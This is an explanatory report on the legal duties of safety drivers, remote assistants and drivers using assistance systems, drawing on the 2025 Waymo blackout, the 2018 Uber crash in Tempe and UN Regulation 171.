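# How regulators set the duties of people who use or remotely control autonomous systems

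## The people closest to an autonomous system, and what regulators can require of them

Cars, drones and weapons that can run without continuous human control still have people close to them. Some sit in the driver's seat and watch the road. Others drive from a desk over a mobile network, or wait at a screen until a vehicle sends them a question. Legislatures and regulators decide who may do this work, what training and equipment it takes, and who answers for the result when something goes wrong. Much of this law is new. California has allowed driverless cars on its roads since 2018, but it added rules for the people who advise those cars from a distance only in April 2026, in a package that California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced. (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues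 the permits.)

When a robotaxi run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, reaches a junction in San Francisco where the traffic light has gone dark, it is designed to treat the junction as a four-way stop, halting and waiting its turn before it goes. Sometimes the software first sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The worker answers and the car moves on.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic signals across about a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in their requests to remote staff created a backlog, and the slow replies added to the congestion. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a hearing paper, reports that Waymo's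 cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one of those calls was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo suspended the service until Sunday evening, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that images from the day showed some robotaxis blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require freeing one particular car first, which is hard to do if remote staff treat each car as a separate case.

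The worker who answers the request is the closest of many people whose decisions shaped what happened at that junction. The passenger chose the destination. Engineers wrote the four-way-stop rule, and someone at Waymo decided that the cars should ask for confirmation. The company says it set this up out of caution in its early days and had not yet adjusted it to the size of its fleet. Managers decided how many people would be on shift, and police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections. The DMV had given Waymo its permit, the state's Public Utilities Commission had some authority over commercial passenger service, and the legislature had passed the 2012 law that opened public roads to autonomous vehicles. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, emphasized the regulators' responsibility. He said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage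 Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a company mishandles a blackout, regulators are "derelict" if they do not demand some proof that it can handle an earthquake.

### Proximal and distal roles

People in proximal roles directly use, supervise or control a system while it runs. People in distal roles, such as designers, company managers, regulators and legislators, shape its behaviour from further away. The distinction comes from a scale by the philosophers Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), which orders human reasons, and the people who hold them, by how closely they influence what the system does. According to *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025), distal reasons explain why a system adopts a strategy, while proximal reasons explain how it carries the strategy out. Distal reasons are also more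 abstract and work over a longer time.

At the dark signal, the remote worker's reason, "go now", is proximal. The passenger's reason, "get me to the station", is a little less proximal, and "keep the junction clear for fire engines", which belongs to the city and to traffic law, is less proximal still. These reasons can conflict. A car that waits for permission to go is following its designers' cautious rule even though the fire department needs the junction clear. Proximity here doesn't depend on physical distance, so a worker in another country who answers this car's request is more proximal than a Waymo engineer who lives on the corner.

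The scale is part of the theory of meaningful human control. The phrase comes from the political debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats used it for years without agreeing on what it required. In 2018 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave it two conditions, neither of which requires anyone to be operating the controls. The tracking condition holds when the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition holds when at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can and cannot do, and that they are morally responsible for its behaviour.

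The cars that stood waiting in San Francisco did poorly on the tracking test, because the city's need for clear junctions had no effect on them until Waymo ordered the fleet to pull over. Tracing is harder to judge, because a remote worker may understand one car very well and still be unable to shorten the queue of requests. The theory also implies that adding a human step does not always add human control. After the blackout, Waymo sent its cars information about power failures so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. If the cars then do what the city, the passengers and the other drivers want, that change increases human control over them, even though people make fewer of the individual decisions.

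Calvert reports that Cummings, writing about weapons in 2019, objected to the concept. Cummings argued that because people make mistakes when they work with automation, and machines already outperform them at some tasks, governments should certify the machine for those tasks instead of insisting on a human controller. Calvert answers that a certifier is also a human, in a distal role, so certification is itself a form of human control. That seems right, but it stretches the meaning of "control". If every official who signed a certificate counts as being in control, the concept no longer helps a regulator decide which people need rules.

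The distal end of the scale does help explain how a government can get its way without being present. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) describes two ways in which control can improve: implicit proximal updating, in which drivers and software learn from experience on the road, and explicit distal updating, in which someone outside deliberately changes the system or the person. Its best example concerns video games. From late 2020, Tesla's cars allowed people to play games on the central screen while the car was moving, and nothing stopped a driver from playing while supposed to be supervising the automation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation in late 2021 that covered more than half a million cars. The following week, Tesla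 sent out software that locked the games whenever the car was in motion, so the investigation changed what all those drivers could do without a rule addressed to any of them.

Governments can also regulate the driver, for example by making training compulsory. Calvert and colleagues cite an experiment by Shaw and others (2020) in which drivers who had only read the manual took almost ten times as long to give the road their full attention, when they needed to, as drivers with training specific to automated vehicles. Requiring such training changes behaviour at the wheel as surely as regulating the software does. In the games case, they point out that locking the screen removed one distraction but left the boredom that makes drivers look for distractions.

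### Who drives, and who is the fallback

Regulators borrow much of their vocabulary from the levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering society. The levels run from 0 to 5, and levels 2, 3 and 4 matter most for people's duties. Each level specifies who performs the dynamic driving task (the real-time work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to it) and who is the fallback when the system fails or reaches the edge of its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and hours its makers designed it for).

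| Level | Who drives | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (driver assistance) | The person, while the system steers and controls speed | The person, at once, and often with no warning |
| 3 | The system, within its operational design domain | The person, when the system requests it |
| 4 | The system, within its operational design domain | The system, which brings the vehicle to a safe stop |

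Lawyers and engineers reserve the term "automated driving system" for levels 3 and up. The safe stop at level 4 is called the minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the 2026 rules, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

Levels 2 and 3 are difficult to regulate because both depend on a person who has little to do until they suddenly have to take control. Naming that person as the fallback in law does not ensure that they will react quickly. Calvert and colleagues cite a finding that people take between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from an automated car. At 100 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 55 metres in 2 seconds and more than 700 metres in 26.

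The problem at level 4 is different, because the table has no role for anyone outside the vehicle. A level 4 car can act as its own fallback in the engineering sense, but a robotaxi that has stopped safely may still be blocking a tram line, and someone has to get it moving. California now has a separate term, "vehicle immobilization", for the worst of these stops, in which the vehicle halts in a live traffic lane and stays there until someone retrieves it or drives it away, either from the driver's seat or remotely.

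### Four proximal roles

The most familiar user is the person in the seat, who may be an owner using driver assistance, someone who must respond when a level 3 car requests a takeover, or a safety driver whom a company employs to watch a test vehicle. California's definition requires a safety driver to monitor the road, supervise the automated driving system, and be able to take over physical control at any time and act as fallback immediately. Under the same rules, a robotaxi passenger may summon the car and enter a destination but has no part in operating it.

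A remote driver does some or all of the dynamic driving task in real time from somewhere other than the driver's seat. The work is ordinary driving, but with a delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on its inquiry into seven American companies, cites research suggesting that a lag of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car going 50 kilometres an hour travels about four metres in that time.

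A remote supervisor watches or stands by for one or more vehicles and can step in or stop them, but otherwise leaves the driving to the system. Calvert places remote supervisors on the boundary between proximal and distal, but counts them as proximal because they can act on the vehicle directly.

A remote assistant, such as the worker at the dark signal, gives an automated vehicle information, advice or a new goal without driving it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the job is very unlike supervision. Assistants respond to requests from the software rather than monitoring vehicles, and the software can use or reject their answers. In the most complex situations, they may even propose a path for the car to follow, according to Waymo (2024), which adds that the car "independently remains in control of driving".

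Drivers have stricter duties than assistants, but the line between the two roles is unclear. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that a worker who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is already doing part of the driving. California's rules give him some support. They define the driving task to include "object and event detection, recognition, classification", which surely covers recognising a red light. But they also define an assistant as someone who supplies information when a vehicle meets a situation it cannot manage, and telling a car the colour of a light fits that definition too.

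The companies say their software checks the advice, so a bad answer does no harm. The inquiry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found a counterexample in a federal crash investigator's file: a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The case shows that an assistant's error can lead to a traffic violation, but not how often the software misses such errors. Outsiders cannot work out that rate because no company would disclose how often its cars ask for help. The same inquiry found that Tesla lets its remote assistants take control and drive at up to 10 miles an hour, which makes them remote drivers while they do so.

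### Direct and indirect control

A regulator worried about any of this can focus on the person or the machine. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, give the standard account of that choice. They read American policy documents from 2012 to 2018 on weapons and road vehicles to find out what officials meant when they called for human control, and found that the term covered two different things.

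Direct control means that a person can act on the system while it operates. The person may be in the loop, controlling the system continuously as an ordinary driver does, or on the loop, able to override a system that acts on its own. Remote control can take either form. Indirect control, or control by design, means that people have grounds to trust the system before anyone switches it on, because its makers have tested and verified it and it behaves predictably. Firlej and Taeihagh include here any ethical rules that designers build in for unavoidable crashes, and note that regulators had done almost nothing about such rules.

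Regulators of weapons and road vehicles took different approaches to human control. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons called for human judgment and supported it with both direct and indirect control. The Department of Transportation, in its 2018 guidance, no longer assumed that a vehicle needed a human driver, and state rules varied. Illinois and Connecticut wanted a licensed driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over. Florida had dropped that requirement. California allowed the seat to be empty if the company linked the car to a remote operator. The two authors saw California's approach as a mixture of direct and indirect control, with the human as a last resort.

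Firlej and Taeihagh's most useful passage is a hypothetical about a weapon that picks its own targets while a human holds a veto but has very little time to use it. The human has a formal right to override the weapon, but whether that gives them real control depends on how much they can see, how long they have, and whether anyone has told them when they should use the veto. Firlej and Taeihagh found no guidance on that last point in the directive. The same problem arises on roads, where a safety driver with a brake pedal and half a second to use it has direct control in name only.

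The typology is dated in that remote assistants do not fit it. A remote assistant waits for requests and gives advice that the software may reject, so the assistant is not in the loop and is barely on it. California's 2026 rules move assistants back towards the loop by requiring that they be able to immobilise a vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop. But an assistant who is not watching will use that power only after someone has alerted them.

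### What regulators can require

Regulators have fairly few ways to influence the people closest to an autonomous system, and the California State Assembly's paper contains an example of nearly every one.

- Licence and training: a remote driver in California must have held a driving licence for three years and have no negligent-operator points on it. The company must describe its training to the DMV.
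- Location: the DMV accepts foreign driving licences, so a company may employ its remote staff abroad. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas.
- Supervision ratio, the number of vehicles for which one person is responsible at once: a regulator can cap it, or leave it to the company. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at a time for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. That was the company's own staffing decision.
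- Working hours: the remote driver of a heavy truck may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. California sets no such limit for remote drivers of cars.
- Required abilities: remote drivers and assistants must be able to immobilise the vehicle and follow the instructions of police and firefighters.
- Required equipment: the vehicle must carry a two-way voice link, so that an officer standing beside it can reach remote staff within 30 seconds.
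- Record-keeping: companies must report each immobilisation, including how long it lasted and whether the vehicle blocked an emergency crew.
- Liability and immunity: a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to the manufacturer. A legislature can also do the reverse and shield a person from liability for what the system does.

Most of these are forms of direct control in Firlej and Taeihagh's sense, because they are meant to ensure that a capable person can act. Equipment and records also serve indirect control, since the regulator can use them to check whether the design works. The ratio of assistants to cars probably mattered most in the blackout. One assistant for 43 cars is plenty when requests come in at different times, but far too few when a third of the city loses power and many cars need help at once.

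Liability rules determine who pays when the other measures fail. California requires a company that tests autonomous vehicles to show that it can pay at least $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or self-insurance, under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*. But the California State Assembly paper points out that the notice a police officer issues has no set penalty, whereas a human driver who gets a ticket pays a fine and can eventually lose their licence. If the law is strict with individuals and lenient with companies, the person nearest the machine may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A stricter licensing test for remote staff would not have shortened the dispatcher's 53 minutes on hold, and neither would the threat of a fine against whoever finally answered. The new rule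 on emergency calls, in force since July 2026, addresses the delay more directly by requiring the company to staff the line so that someone who knows the vehicle's situation answers within 30 seconds.

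## The 2018 Uber test-car death in Arizona and the duties of the safety driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver whom Uber paid to watch the road and take over when necessary, was behind the wheel. This was the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle, and Vasquez is the only person prosecutors charged over it.

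### What Arizona required of a test driver

Uber had moved its test cars to Arizona at the end of 2016, after California's DMV ordered them off the streets of San Francisco because the company would not apply for permits. The law firm Snell & Wilmer found four Arizona rules in an executive order that Governor Doug Ducey had issued in August 2015. The developer had to authorise whoever operated the car. That person needed an American driving licence and had to be able to direct the car "if assistance is required". The owner had to show proof of financial responsibility, which usually means insurance. The order also called for monitoring of the vehicles but did not specify who should do it or how closely.

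Even these rules may not have applied to Uber. The order applied them to "such pilot programs", and the summary in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation* mentions pilot programmes only in connection with universities. The federal crash investigators read the order as requiring only one thing about operation, that someone inside or outside the car should direct its movement if necessary.

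Ducey issued a second order on 1 March 2018, 17 days before the crash. Companies that wanted to run cars with nobody inside now had to tell the state in writing that, among other things, the cars could reach a minimal risk condition. Companies with a person in the car only had to obey existing law, so Uber filed nothing. The order in effect treated a car with a person inside as safe, which is reasonable only if that person is paying attention.

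Ordinary traffic law covered part of the job. Arizona drivers must take due care to avoid pedestrians and may not watch video on a screen while driving. Uber decided everything else, including how to select and train its drivers, how long they could drive (ten hours at most), and how many people to put in each car. It told drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and it banned phones. The state did not check whether any of this happened.

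### The last six seconds

The best account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot regulate. Its investigators had data from the car and video from a camera facing the driver.

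The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 miles an hour (71 km/h), or roughly 20 metres a second. The distances below are calculated from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Metres left | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 118 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 110 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
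| 5.2 | 102 | Lidar (laser ranging) registers an unknown, static object | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 82 | Classifies her as a vehicle again | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 74 to 52 | Alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 50 | Classifies her as a bicycle, static | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 28 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
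| 1.2 | 22 | Bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | Looking down |
| 1 | 18 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | 4 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | Disengages as she takes the wheel | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour (63 km/h). Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors worked, but each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions. Without a history of her movement, it predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because its training course had drivers practise with motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

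Uber's engineers were worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. So whenever the software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited for one second while it checked the hazard, or until the driver took control. The car did not alert the driver when this delay began. If the system could still avoid a crash after the delay, it braked as hard as its settings allowed. If it couldn't, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. In Tempe, the alert sounded when the car was four metres from Herzberg.

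Tempe police calculated that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 43 miles an hour in about 21 metres. The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the software recognised the emergency, so full braking at that moment might just have saved her. However, Uber's settings capped the system's braking at 0.71 g and limited how quickly it could build up.

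The Volvo came with a factory-installed emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. These results warrant some caution because Volvo was simulating its own product and assumed ideal sensors, but a British track test with a dummy and a bicycle supported them.

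That system was off and Uber's own software could not predict Herzberg's path, so Vasquez was the only remaining safeguard. She could probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from where it hit Herzberg. The view was clear and the streetlights were working. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

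Vasquez spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap, and she glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. Records from a video service showed that her account streamed a television show throughout the drive. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet had logged no interaction at the time. Her lawyers later gave a different account, which was never tested at trial. They said she had been listening to the show and looking at work messages on a company phone, Lauren Smiley reported in Wired in 2022.

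### Why people are bad at watching machines

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not automate, including noticing when the automation has failed. Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

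She drew on Norman Mackworth, who studied the problem in the 1940s because British radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15 percent of these double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

Reliable automation makes people worse at monitoring it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), whose experiment the NTSB cites, had people perform two simulated flying tasks by hand while watching for failures in an automatic system that monitored the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the failures when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when it alternated between high and low. People whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them, so the extra work also contributed to the missed failures.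 Psychologists call this under-monitoring automation complacency.

The decline in attention over time that Mackworth found doesn't fit the Tempe crash very well. Vasquez put her phone in the console before she left the garage, and the 26.5-second look came only about a quarter of an hour after she reached public roads. Complacency that had built up over months is a better explanation. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, which gave her a strong reason to expect the car to handle it again.

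Even so, the experiments measured how often people miss things while they are trying to watch, whereas setting up a television show is a choice, one that most of Uber's drivers may never have made. The research does support the prediction that if a company employs hundreds of people to watch cars that rarely fail, some of them will stop watching. Uber had evidence of this, having caught 18 drivers breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine.

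### What the investigators blamed, and what regulators did about it

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, because of her phone, as the probable cause. It next found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing drivers ineffectively, and failing to take adequate measures against complacency. Last, it cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing. This ranking has no legal force, because the agency does not assign fault and federal law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages.

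Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the safety driver, with a tablet to make recording easier, which let it run more cars. The driver no longer had a colleague who could help watch the road and who would have noticed if the driver was watching a television show. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a separate statement that Uber, like its driver, had grown complacent because everything was going so well.

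The other decision was to install cameras facing the drivers but rarely review the footage. Managers said they usually checked a video only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash, and Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Reviewing a few minutes of each driver's video every week would have cost Uber little and, judging by her behavior that night, would very likely have caught her.

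When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and kept to 25 miles an hour. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. In 2020, Uber announced the sale of its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company.

Regulators did less. The NTSB recommended that the federal regulator, NHTSA, require anyone testing automated cars on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and that NHTSA evaluate whether each plan included adequate monitoring of drivers. These reports were voluntary, and only 16 companies had filed one, while California alone had issued 62 testing permits. In a covering letter, the NTSB (2019) asked for a response within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) replied in March 2020 but did not make the reports compulsory.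 In June 2021 it instead ordered companies to report crashes, which gives it information only after a crash has happened.

The recommendation to Arizona was to require an application with a plan for managing inattentive drivers, and to have a group of experts review it before the state issued a permit. The autonomous vehicle law that the Arizona Legislature passed in 2021 includes neither requirement. It requires a licensed driver who can take back some or all of the driving, but it does not mention watching the road. California's current definition of a test driver includes monitoring. On the state transportation department's page *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITH Driver*, there is a form in which companies affirm that only trained and authorised people will operate or monitor their cars. Companies do not have to explain on the form how they will keep those people attentive.

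The 2021 law also treats the automated driving system, when engaged, as the driver for assessing compliance with traffic law. Read literally, this could mean that Arizona's ban on watching video at the wheel no longer applies to a safety driver whose car is driving itself. The department's form suggests that the ban may still apply, since it warns that the "person testing or operating" the system may receive a citation, though that person could be the company or the employee.

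Pennsylvania, where Uber had its self-driving headquarters according to the NTSB, learned more from the crash than Arizona did. In July 2018, its transportation department published guidance that required companies testing above 25 miles an hour to put a second person in the front of the car or give a lone driver enhanced training. Officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had applied by the time of the investigation.

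### The prosecution

The county attorney in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because his office had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote in a letter that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She gave little reasoning, returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended further expert analysis of what the driver could have seen.

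Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. According to the Arizona State Law Journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, the offence was an undesignated felony, which the court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

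The same article classifies the car as level 3 and asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. The NTSB describes the system as level 4 in intent, since Uber was building a car that would need no driver. But Vasquez had the duties of a driver using a level 2 system. She had to watch constantly and take over without warning, even though the car drove well enough to make watching seem pointless.

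### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

Madeleine Elish developed the idea of the moral crumple zone in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Control has spread across many people and machines, but the law and the public still treat one person as being in control.

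One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts stressed the operators' mistakes, although a light on their panel had misled them. The light showed only that the system had sent a valve the command to close, and the valve was still open. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors iced over, which caused the autopilot to disconnect, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, lost control.

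Vasquez, the safety driver, did not choose to disable the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, to suppress emergency braking in Uber's own system, or to work alone. The people who made those choices faced no charges, and Uber's changes after the crash suggest that better choices had been available.

But Vasquez was better placed than Elish's operators, who were trying to do their jobs with misleading instruments or too little practice. She had three weeks of training, a clear view, a working brake pedal and one main duty, for which Uber paid her. She knew that the company banned phones. She had little control over the software, but she had almost complete control over whether the car stopped, at least until the last second or so. Herzberg was also entitled to expect the person behind the wheel to be watching the road. If the law excused safety drivers because monitoring is dull, it would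 be hard to justify putting them in the cars at all.

I think the reply succeeds as a defence of holding Vasquez responsible, and fails as a defence of stopping there.

The safety driver's neglect explains why nobody was watching the road that night, but decisions at Uber made a single lapse in attention enough to kill someone. Arizona's ordinary traffic law gave safety drivers at least a few duties, but the state did not require their employer to supervise them, keep a second person in the car or leave the factory automatic braking on. This probably made it harder to build a case against Uber, because a prosecutor could not point to a specific rule about supervision that the company had broken.

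## Driver assistance: rules that make the car check on the driver

Uber's managers could have reviewed footage of their safety drivers, but a private owner who uses driver assistance has no manager, no shift limit and usually no training. The law treats that owner as the driver for the whole journey, with all of a driver's ordinary duties, however much of the steering the car does. Police can do little to enforce those duties, because from outside the car an attentive driver looks much like one who is daydreaming. Regulators have mostly left the driver's duties unchanged and instead required manufacturers to build cars that detect when the driver stops paying attention.

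The most detailed set of such duties is *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The European Union and many other countries apply UNECE's vehicle rules, but the United States does not. The regulation took effect in September 2024 and covers level 2 systems. Systems that let the driver stop watching come under separate rules. The regulation affects drivers through requirements on the car, and UNECE writes in the introduction that it is "not intended to establish requirements applicable to drivers".

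### From a glance away to a stopped car

The assistance may start only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car can monitor them. The car must also have automatic emergency braking, which the assistance may not switch off. Uber's test car in Tempe would not have met the braking requirement.

The car monitors the driver for two kinds of disengagement. Drivers are "motorically" disengaged when their hands are off the wheel, and "visually" disengaged when their eyes, or failing that their head, point away from any area relevant to driving. The manufacturer decides which areas are relevant, but cannot include the dashboard. Drivers who look away must look back for at least a fifth of a second before the car may count them as visually engaged again.

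These are the latest times at which a car travelling above 10 km/h must respond to a driver who looks away and does not look back. The distances assume a speed of 100 km/h.

| Seconds since looking away | Metres travelled | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | Ask the driver to look at the road |
| 8 | 220 | Repeat the request more intensely, with sound or vibration |
| 13 | 360 | Tell the driver to take over at once |
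| 18 | 500 | Begin bringing itself to a safe stop |

Manufacturers can warn earlier and skip stages. The sequence is slower when the driver's hands are off the wheel. The first request comes after 5 seconds, or after 10 if the car can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. Sound or vibration follows within another 10 seconds, and the car begins to stop at most 10 seconds after that. If the system can start lane changes itself or with the driver's confirmation, it must also be able to move the car towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder while stopping on a highway, where that is safe.

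The lockout rule is weak. A manufacturer has to disable the system for a persistently inattentive driver only after the car has begun more than one emergency stop, and only until the driver restarts the car. A driver could sleep through an entire emergency stop, wake up in a stationary car and legally switch the assistance back on.

The Tempe crash offers a way to test these numbers, although no such rule covered Uber's car. Under Regulation 171, the car would have begun to stop during Vasquez's longest look away from the road. But her last look before the crash lasted only about 5 seconds, so the first compulsory warning could have come as late as the moment she looked up by herself, when the car was already too close to stop. The clause on repeated short glances might have helped, since Vasquez kept looking down, but it contains no numbers. It requires manufacturers to have a strategy and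 gives an immediate warning at the next glance as an example.

### Do the reminders work?

UNECE concedes that monitoring systems cannot directly detect "cognitive disengagement", meaning a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. One of the best experiments on the subject, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor and colleagues, 2018), suggests that this gap is large. Researchers at the carmaker Volvo had 76 people supervise a very reliable driver assistance system on a test track for about half an hour. Then a stationary car or a rubbish bag appeared in the lane, and the system did not avoid it. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, 21 of the 76 crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. Explaining the system's limits beforehand did not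 prevent this.

Drivers also learn how to satisfy the monitor. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, published a study in which 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot drove a Model 3 for a month. Over about 12,000 miles with the system on, they triggered 3,858 attention reminders. Roughly half came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it hard enough for the car to register. Drivers typically responded within about three seconds, and they let far fewer warnings escalate as the month went on. But they also spent more time on other activities, having learned how long they had before a warning and how little it took to cancel one. David Harkey, the institute's president, commented that people will nudge the wheel every few seconds if a car teaches them that this is what paying attention means.

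Fourteen drivers in one model of car is a small sample, and drivers can satisfy a steering-column sensor more easily than a camera that tracks their eyes. Still, the two studies suggest that reminders work well for changing the behaviour the car measures, but much less well for making people ready to intervene. Reminders are still useful, because a driver watching the road has some chance of seeing the obstacle, but that benefit isn't enough to justify letting the car do more of the driving.

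### Hands off the wheel

UNECE has let the car do more anyway. A first set of amendments, which took effect on 26 September 2025 according to UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), allowed systems to skip the hands-on requests and to initiate manoeuvres. In the original version, the driver had to command or confirm a lane change. A UN committee adopted a second set in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). It allows the car to overtake without asking the driver, whose hands can be off the wheel on motorways but must be on it everywhere else, including in cities. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels, criticised this in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) as allowing risky technology.

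Some governments also had doubts. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's representative asked in January 2026 whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's asked something similar. The chair of the drafting group replied that each round of amendments added new uses and was not meant to repair defects in the previous one. That reply does not answer the question, and if nobody has measured how well drivers supervise the existing systems, there is little basis for judging whether they can supervise more capable ones. Norway's representative welcomed the stricter monitoring in the new text but warned that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The car would then be doing nearly everything while the human was still legally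 the driver.

In May 2026 the same working party sent another extension to a November vote. It adds a category called "highway-like road", which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes as having at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between directions and no level crossings or junctions. On these roads, cars could skip the hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h.

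### Tesla's approval in Europe

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands. The approval tested this regulatory approach because Tesla's system takes over more of the driving than its competitors' systems do. According to Electrek (2026), the approval rests partly on Regulation 171 and partly on exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval rules. heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* describes Article 39 as an exception for technology that has no harmonised rules yet.

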